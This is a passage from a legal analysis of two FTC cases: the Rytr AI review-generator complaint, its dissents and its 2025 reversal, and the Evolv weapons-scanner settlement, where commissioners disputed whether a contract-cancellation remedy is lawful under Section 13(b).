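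Under this rule, the maker of the mushroom-identification app described earlier would not be liable just because a market trader misused its labels. The maker might be liable if the trader had asked customer support for help printing thousands of "expert-checked" stickers.

Whether Rytr had reason to know of misuse is a closer question than either dissent suggests. Consumer Reports argued that it did, because Rytr's records showed customers generating thousands of reviews of the same products. Holyoak noted that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr tracked or knew how customers used their drafts. Rytr may not have read its records, but a company arguably ought to notice a subscriber generating fifty reviews an hour. The FTC might have had a stronger case if it had accused Rytr of continuing to serve its most suspicious customers. Instead it condemned the tool itself, and so had to defend the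 claim that almost nobody could use it honestly.

Ferguson was not entirely consistent about the standard. He first stated the rule as "knows, or has reason to know", but ended his discussion by saying that the government must show that the defendant "knew". The difference could decide a case like this one. Holyoak's wording is narrower still. She quoted a court's view that the "critical element" of direct liability is a representation made by the defendant. Read literally, this would excuse a supplier that knew about a customer's fraud but said nothing false itself, whereas Ferguson's rule would not. She joined his statement without reconciling the two positions, and didn't need to, because the FTC had alleged neither that Rytr lied nor that it knew of its customers' lies.

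The *Neovi* decision is hard to reconcile with either dissent, and neither cited it. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where people could create cheques, and did not properly verify that they owned the bank accounts. Judge McKeown held the company liable for unfairness even if it did not actually know of the harm, because its practices had contributed to other people's schemes and the injury was predictable.

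Rytr could fairly reply that the evidence against Qchex was much stronger. Qchex had frozen more than 13,750 accounts for fraud, which had produced nearly 155,000 cheques. It had received thousands of phone complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, and its president testified that he had expected fraud from the beginning. The FTC alleged nothing comparable about Rytr.

### The argument about innovation

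In her dissent, Holyoak predicted that the case would discourage AI development. She warned that developers would take it to mean they could be liable when customers misused "an otherwise neutral product", even if the developers had deceived nobody. She did not give an example of a company that had changed its plans.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) agreed with Holyoak in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024). The trade group supported the other four cases in the sweep, but it saw no difference between Rytr's review tool and its email tool, which could write a fake review just as easily. The FTC (2024) replied in letters to SIIA and other critics that the case was narrow and that it had not concluded that every company offering a review generator was breaking the law. It cited the review tool's unlimited output, the minimal input it required, and the subscribers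 who had generated thousands of reviews.

Consumer Reports offered a clearer limit. It got ChatGPT to write ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington, but argued that the law should treat a general-purpose chatbot differently from a tool built only to write reviews. Anticipating every misuse of a chatbot would cost much more, and restricting it could block more good uses. The distinction is sensible, but the FTC did not make it in the complaint.

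Ferguson made the broadest claims about AI in the two dissents. He wrote that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI", and that the FTC should not "bend the law to get at AI". He also argued that the majority's theory threatened free speech, since it would let the agency ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review. Holyoak joined his statement, and had made a similar argument in her speech. In her own dissent, she argued that the FTC was misusing its power over unfair practices. She did not raise free speech there or argue that the FTC lacked power over AI as such.

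### The final order and its reversal

The FTC individually answered eight public comments. Four criticised the case, two supported the settlement as it stood, and two asked for stricter terms. In one of the last two, three consumer and privacy groups asked that Rytr block prompts clearly meant for producing reviews in bulk. The Commission made no changes and issued the final order on December 16, 2024. The FTC gives the vote as 3-2, with Holyoak and Ferguson again opposed.

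The order lasted about a year. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, five weeks after Holyoak left, Ferguson and Meador voted 2-0 to set the Rytr order aside, with the company's consent. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first step to carry out the plan.

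In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners adopted most of Holyoak's analysis of unfairness. They found that the FTC had not adequately alleged that the tool was likely to injure anyone, or that any injury would outweigh the tool's benefits. They cited her dissent and Ferguson's for the point that nobody had alleged the reviews were ever published. They followed Ferguson on means and instrumentalities, including his rule about knowledge, and repeated his examples of pencils and printers. They did not address her criticism of settlements, and because they cancelled the whole order, they did not need to decide whether a narrower ban would have been lawful.

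Their claim that the original complaint "acknowledges" legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for the user to edit, is weakly supported. In the passage they cited, the FTC said only that the tool generated "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", and it meant this as an accusation. Holyoak had also treated that speed as a benefit, but she presented this as her own argument.

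The Action Plan gave the commissioners a reason to reopen the case, but their finding that the order burdened innovation rested on their conclusion that Rytr had not broken the law. They reasoned that the order therefore protected nobody and that any burden it imposed was undue. They did not identify a product the order had delayed or a developer it had deterred.

Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, defended the decision in the FTC's announcement, saying that condemning a technology because someone might misuse it was inconsistent with the law and "ordered liberty". The agency promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) treats the reversal as a change in the agency's priorities. While the settlement was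 still open for comment, Truth in Advertising had called the dissenters' points "worthy of consideration" in *The Growing AI Conundrum* but still wanted the FTC to act.

Fake reviews remained illegal after the reversal. MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* notes that about five weeks before the Rytr case, the FTC had issued a rule that bans businesses from buying them, including ones written by AI. The legal question about toolmakers remains open. Rytr had no reason to oppose the cancellation, so nobody argued the other side, and the commissioners' reading of Section 5 has been tested in court no more than the theory they rejected.

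## The Evolv case: support for the complaint, dissent from the remedy

In Rytr, Holyoak denied that the company had broken the law. Two months later, she supported the FTC's complaint against Evolv Technologies but objected to one part of the settlement. Her objection was about which remedies Congress allows the agency to seek in court. Ferguson, who had joined her Rytr dissent, disagreed with her on this point.

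### The scanner and the claims

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner for schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to Ferguson, the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Evolv advertised that people could walk through without stopping, taking off their backpacks or emptying their pockets. The FTC said that schools made up half of Evolv's business and that more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanner.

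The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled schools by claiming that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and be faster and more accurate than metal detectors while cutting labour costs by 70 percent. The promised labour savings could matter a great deal to a school's budget. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that one district paid $280,000 for a four-year lease and another $250,000 every year for the security staff who ran the scanners.

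Evolv also heavily promoted its use of AI. In the complaint, as quoted by the lawyers Yaron Dori and John Bowers, the FTC called this "a very deliberate choice". The FTC called the contrast Evolv drew with metal detectors "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal and can sound an alarm at metal objects that are not weapons.

In October 2022, according to the FTC, the scanners at a New York school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50 percent. In another example from the court filing, reported by Gizmodo, Express missed an off-duty police officer's gun but sounded an alarm at a student's lunchbox.

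These failures were connected. The FTC alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that at settings that caught more of them, it stopped too many people carrying laptops and water bottles. Evolv might have been able to support either claim at some setting, but it advertised both together. In 2023 it introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but told customers that the scanners would still miss some and give more false alarms, and might need more staff. It also advised schools to send harmless items around the scanner on conveyor belts, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

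The complaint's second count concerned a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a university-based research centre. Evolv promoted the report as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences, and that it disclosed none of this. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of the report. In the 25-page public version, Express performed relatively well. The 52-page version, which the technology firm IPVM obtained through a records request, shows that Express missed two very small handguns and detected only 58 percent of knives.

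Evolv denied the allegations. Its interim chief executive said in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) that the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. But allegations that Express, a weapons scanner, missed guns and knives are plainly about how well it works, even though the FTC only had to show that Evolv had overstated what the scanner could do, not that it was useless.

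The Commission voted 5-0 on November 26, 2024 to file the complaint and proposed settlement in federal court. In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she supported both counts without reservation and called the action important for stopping deception in the market for school security. She wanted to protect the schools that had bought the scanners and the children and teenagers whose safety partly depended on them.

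### The right to cancel

The settlement has two main parts. Part I bars Evolv from making claims about matters such as weapons detection, false alarms, labour costs and its use of AI unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Holyoak accepted this part, which resembles the orders against DoNotPay and IntelliVision.

She objected to Part II of the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Part II required Evolv to email certain schools and school districts within seven days to tell them they had 60 days to cancel their contracts. A customer could cancel immediately or choose a convenient date, such as the end of a term, and would then owe only fees already due. The order did not require Evolv to return any money.

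The offer went only to schools and districts that signed up between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023. It excluded those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The FTC did not explain these exclusions in the order. Presumably, customers that had tried Express before buying it, or had bought more after using it, were less likely to have relied on Evolv's advertising.

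### Holyoak's objection

The FTC had sued under Section 13(b), which allows an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Holyoak pointed out that the section does not mention changing contracts.

Section 19, as codified in the U.S. Code, lists remedies that include "rescission or reformation of contracts", refunds, damages and public notification. Rescission undoes a contract, and reformation rewrites its terms. Holyoak reasoned that if Congress named these remedies in Section 19 and left them out of the other section at issue, a court cannot read them into that section.

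She then argued that Part II was such a remedy even though it took the form of a notice. The contracts gave schools no right to cancel, so if a school had left early, Evolv could have demanded the unpaid fees for the whole term. It could no longer do so once the notice went out. Evolv therefore had to rewrite its contracts or ignore them, and schools received what she called a "de facto refund" by avoiding future bills.

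Her main authority was the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies had made payday loans on misleading terms. A customer who borrowed $300 would expect to repay $390, but could end up paying $975 because the fine print renewed the loan automatically. A lower court had relied on Section 13(b) to order Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) did not give it the power to order that payment.

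Justice Breyer gave two main reasons. First, an injunction usually deals with present or future harm, while an order to repay money deals with past harm. Second, Congress attached conditions to Section 19. Unless a company has broken an FTC rule, the agency must first obtain a final administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Section 19 also sets time limits. Breyer thought it highly unlikely that Congress would have written these conditions if the FTC could get the same money under Section 13(b) without meeting them.

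The second reason helps Holyoak more than the first. Part II is forward-looking, and the *AMG* decision did not address cancelling future payments. But Section 19 lists undoing and rewriting contracts alongside refunds, under the same conditions. If the FTC cannot avoid those conditions to get a refund, it is hard to see why it could avoid them to rewrite a contract.

The comparison between the two sections has limits, because Section 19 also lists public notification. If every remedy on that list were unavailable under Section 13(b), a court could not even order a company to tell customers about a settlement. The Supreme Court mentioned a 1981 case in which a court had used Section 13(b) to make a company notify past customers of their warranty rights, but did not say whether that order was proper. Holyoak objected to the new right that Evolv had to announce and did not argue that notices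 in general were unlawful.

In a footnote, Holyoak tested Ferguson's view with the example of a car dealer who deceives a customer into buying an extended warranty and a service contract along with a new car. She wrote that Ferguson's view would let the FTC use an injunction to undo the purchase. She doubted that the Supreme Court would agree, because she thought an injunction should stop the dealer from misleading people in future and leave redress for past purchases to other laws.

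### Ferguson's reply

Ferguson called Holyoak's view "sensible" and conceded that Part II was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority, but he supported it. He first considered whether Evolv was still breaking the law. The sales pitches were in the past, but the complaint alleged that Evolv was still using contracts it had won through them and was implicitly threatening to enforce those contracts against schools that wanted to leave. Enforcing a contract obtained by deception seemed to Ferguson to be a continuing deception, which is the kind of violation Section 13(b) covers.

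He found it harder to decide whether Part II was an injunction. As injunctions usually do, it required Evolv to do something (send the notice) and to stop doing something else (collect future fees). But it also resembled rescission, so he looked at what that word meant in judge-made contract law. Someone who signs a contract because of a material misrepresentation can choose to get out of it, even if the contract has no cancellation clause. Rescission then ends both sides' future duties and, as far as possible, puts them back where they were before they signed, which includes returning the customer's money.

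Part II ended the future duties but returned nothing. Ferguson concluded that it was an injunction and did not "undo" a contract in the sense Holyoak meant. This also answers part of her car example, because an order like Part II would not recover any of the price if the customer had paid for the warranty in full on the first day. It would stop the remaining payments if the customer was paying monthly, and the two commissioners disagreed about that case.

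His point about existing contract law is a good response to Holyoak's claim that the notice created a new right. A school that Evolv had deceived might already have been entitled to leave. But if Evolv objected, the school would have had to prove the deception, whereas Part II let every eligible customer leave without proving anything, even though Evolv had admitted no wrongdoing.

The rest of Ferguson's reply is weaker. He described the ending of future duties as a "form of rescission relief", so his argument depends on partial rescission not counting as rescission. He quoted a 1920 treatise that likened ending future duties to a perpetual injunction. This helps show that the two remedies overlap, but not that Congress meant to include this form of rescission in Section 13(b). He also did not answer Holyoak's argument about reformation. She concluded that Part II rewrote the contracts, and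 a court can rewrite a contract without returning any money.

### The same contract under each view

Suppose a school district signs a four-year contract for scanners at $5,000 a month, or $240,000 in total. After 20 months it has paid $95,000 and is one month behind, so it owes $5,000. The remaining 28 months will cost $140,000. The district then learns that the seller's claims were deceptive.

| | Section 13(b) as Holyoak read it | Section 13(b) as Ferguson read it | Full rescission under Section 19 |
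|---|---|---|---|
| $95,000 already paid | The seller keeps it | The seller keeps it | The district can recover it |
| $5,000 overdue | The district still owes it | The district still owes it | The district no longer owes it |
| $140,000 for the remaining months | The district still owes it | The district can cancel and owe nothing | The district no longer owes it |
| Total cost to the district | $240,000 | $100,000 | Nothing, or a charge for the months of use |

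The two commissioners disagreed only about the $140,000. Both thought the FTC needed Section 19 to recover the $95,000. Under Holyoak's view, the seller would have to stop making the false claims, but the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to release the district from the contract. The district could still sue over the contract on its own.

The agency could also have tried Section 19 against Evolv. It would have had to start an administrative case within three years of the deception. There was still time in November 2024, because the earliest contracts covered by Part II dated from April 2022. That route would have been slower, and the FTC would have had to prove more.

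### Why she accepted other payments

Holyoak objected to the FTC relieving schools of future bills, yet she voted for settlements that required payments from DoNotPay and accessiBe. She did not address the difference in her Evolv statement or in the statements she wrote or joined in those two cases. The reason is probably procedural. The FTC settled with DoNotPay and accessiBe through its own administrative process, not in court under Section 13(b), and the Supreme Court had expressly left the agency free to seek restitution through that process and Section 19. Treating the two routes differently would also be consistent with Holyoak's approach in the Arise case, where she took care to say which legal provision justified the money.

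This explanation is incomplete, because no court had found that DoNotPay or accessiBe acted dishonestly, as Section 19 would require in an ordinary deception case. Both companies had agreed to pay, and Evolv had also agreed to Part II. Holyoak may have thought that a company can agree to pay an agency to avoid a later lawsuit, but that its agreement cannot give a federal court a power that Congress withheld. If so, she might have accepted the same right to cancel in an administrative settlement with Evolv.

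### The order and the cancellations

Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson signed the order, including Part II, on December 5, 2024. The order cites Section 13(b) but does not discuss whether that section permits a right to cancel. Evolv and the FTC had both asked him to approve it, so neither argued Holyoak's position, and his signature does little to settle the question. A month later, the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *The Dueling Views Of FTC Commissioners Ferguson And Holyoak* (2025) noted that one of the two would probably soon lead the agency. Ferguson, whose reading gives the FTC more power, got the job.

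Part II had a small effect on Evolv's business. According to SecurityInfoWatch, the provision covered 237 scanners, about 4 percent of those in use, and put $3.9 million in annual revenue and $10.5 million in remaining contract payments at risk. Evolv (2025) announced the following March that 5 of the 65 eligible customers had cancelled. Those five had 24 scanners, worth about $445,000 a year, and all asked to keep them until the end of the school year. If their contracts had the average time left, they avoided roughly $750,000 in later payments.

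Evolv said the result showed that its customers were satisfied. Some probably were, since four of the 65 had bought more scanners after the settlement. Other schools may have stayed because, if they canceled, they would get no money back and would have to find another way to screen students.
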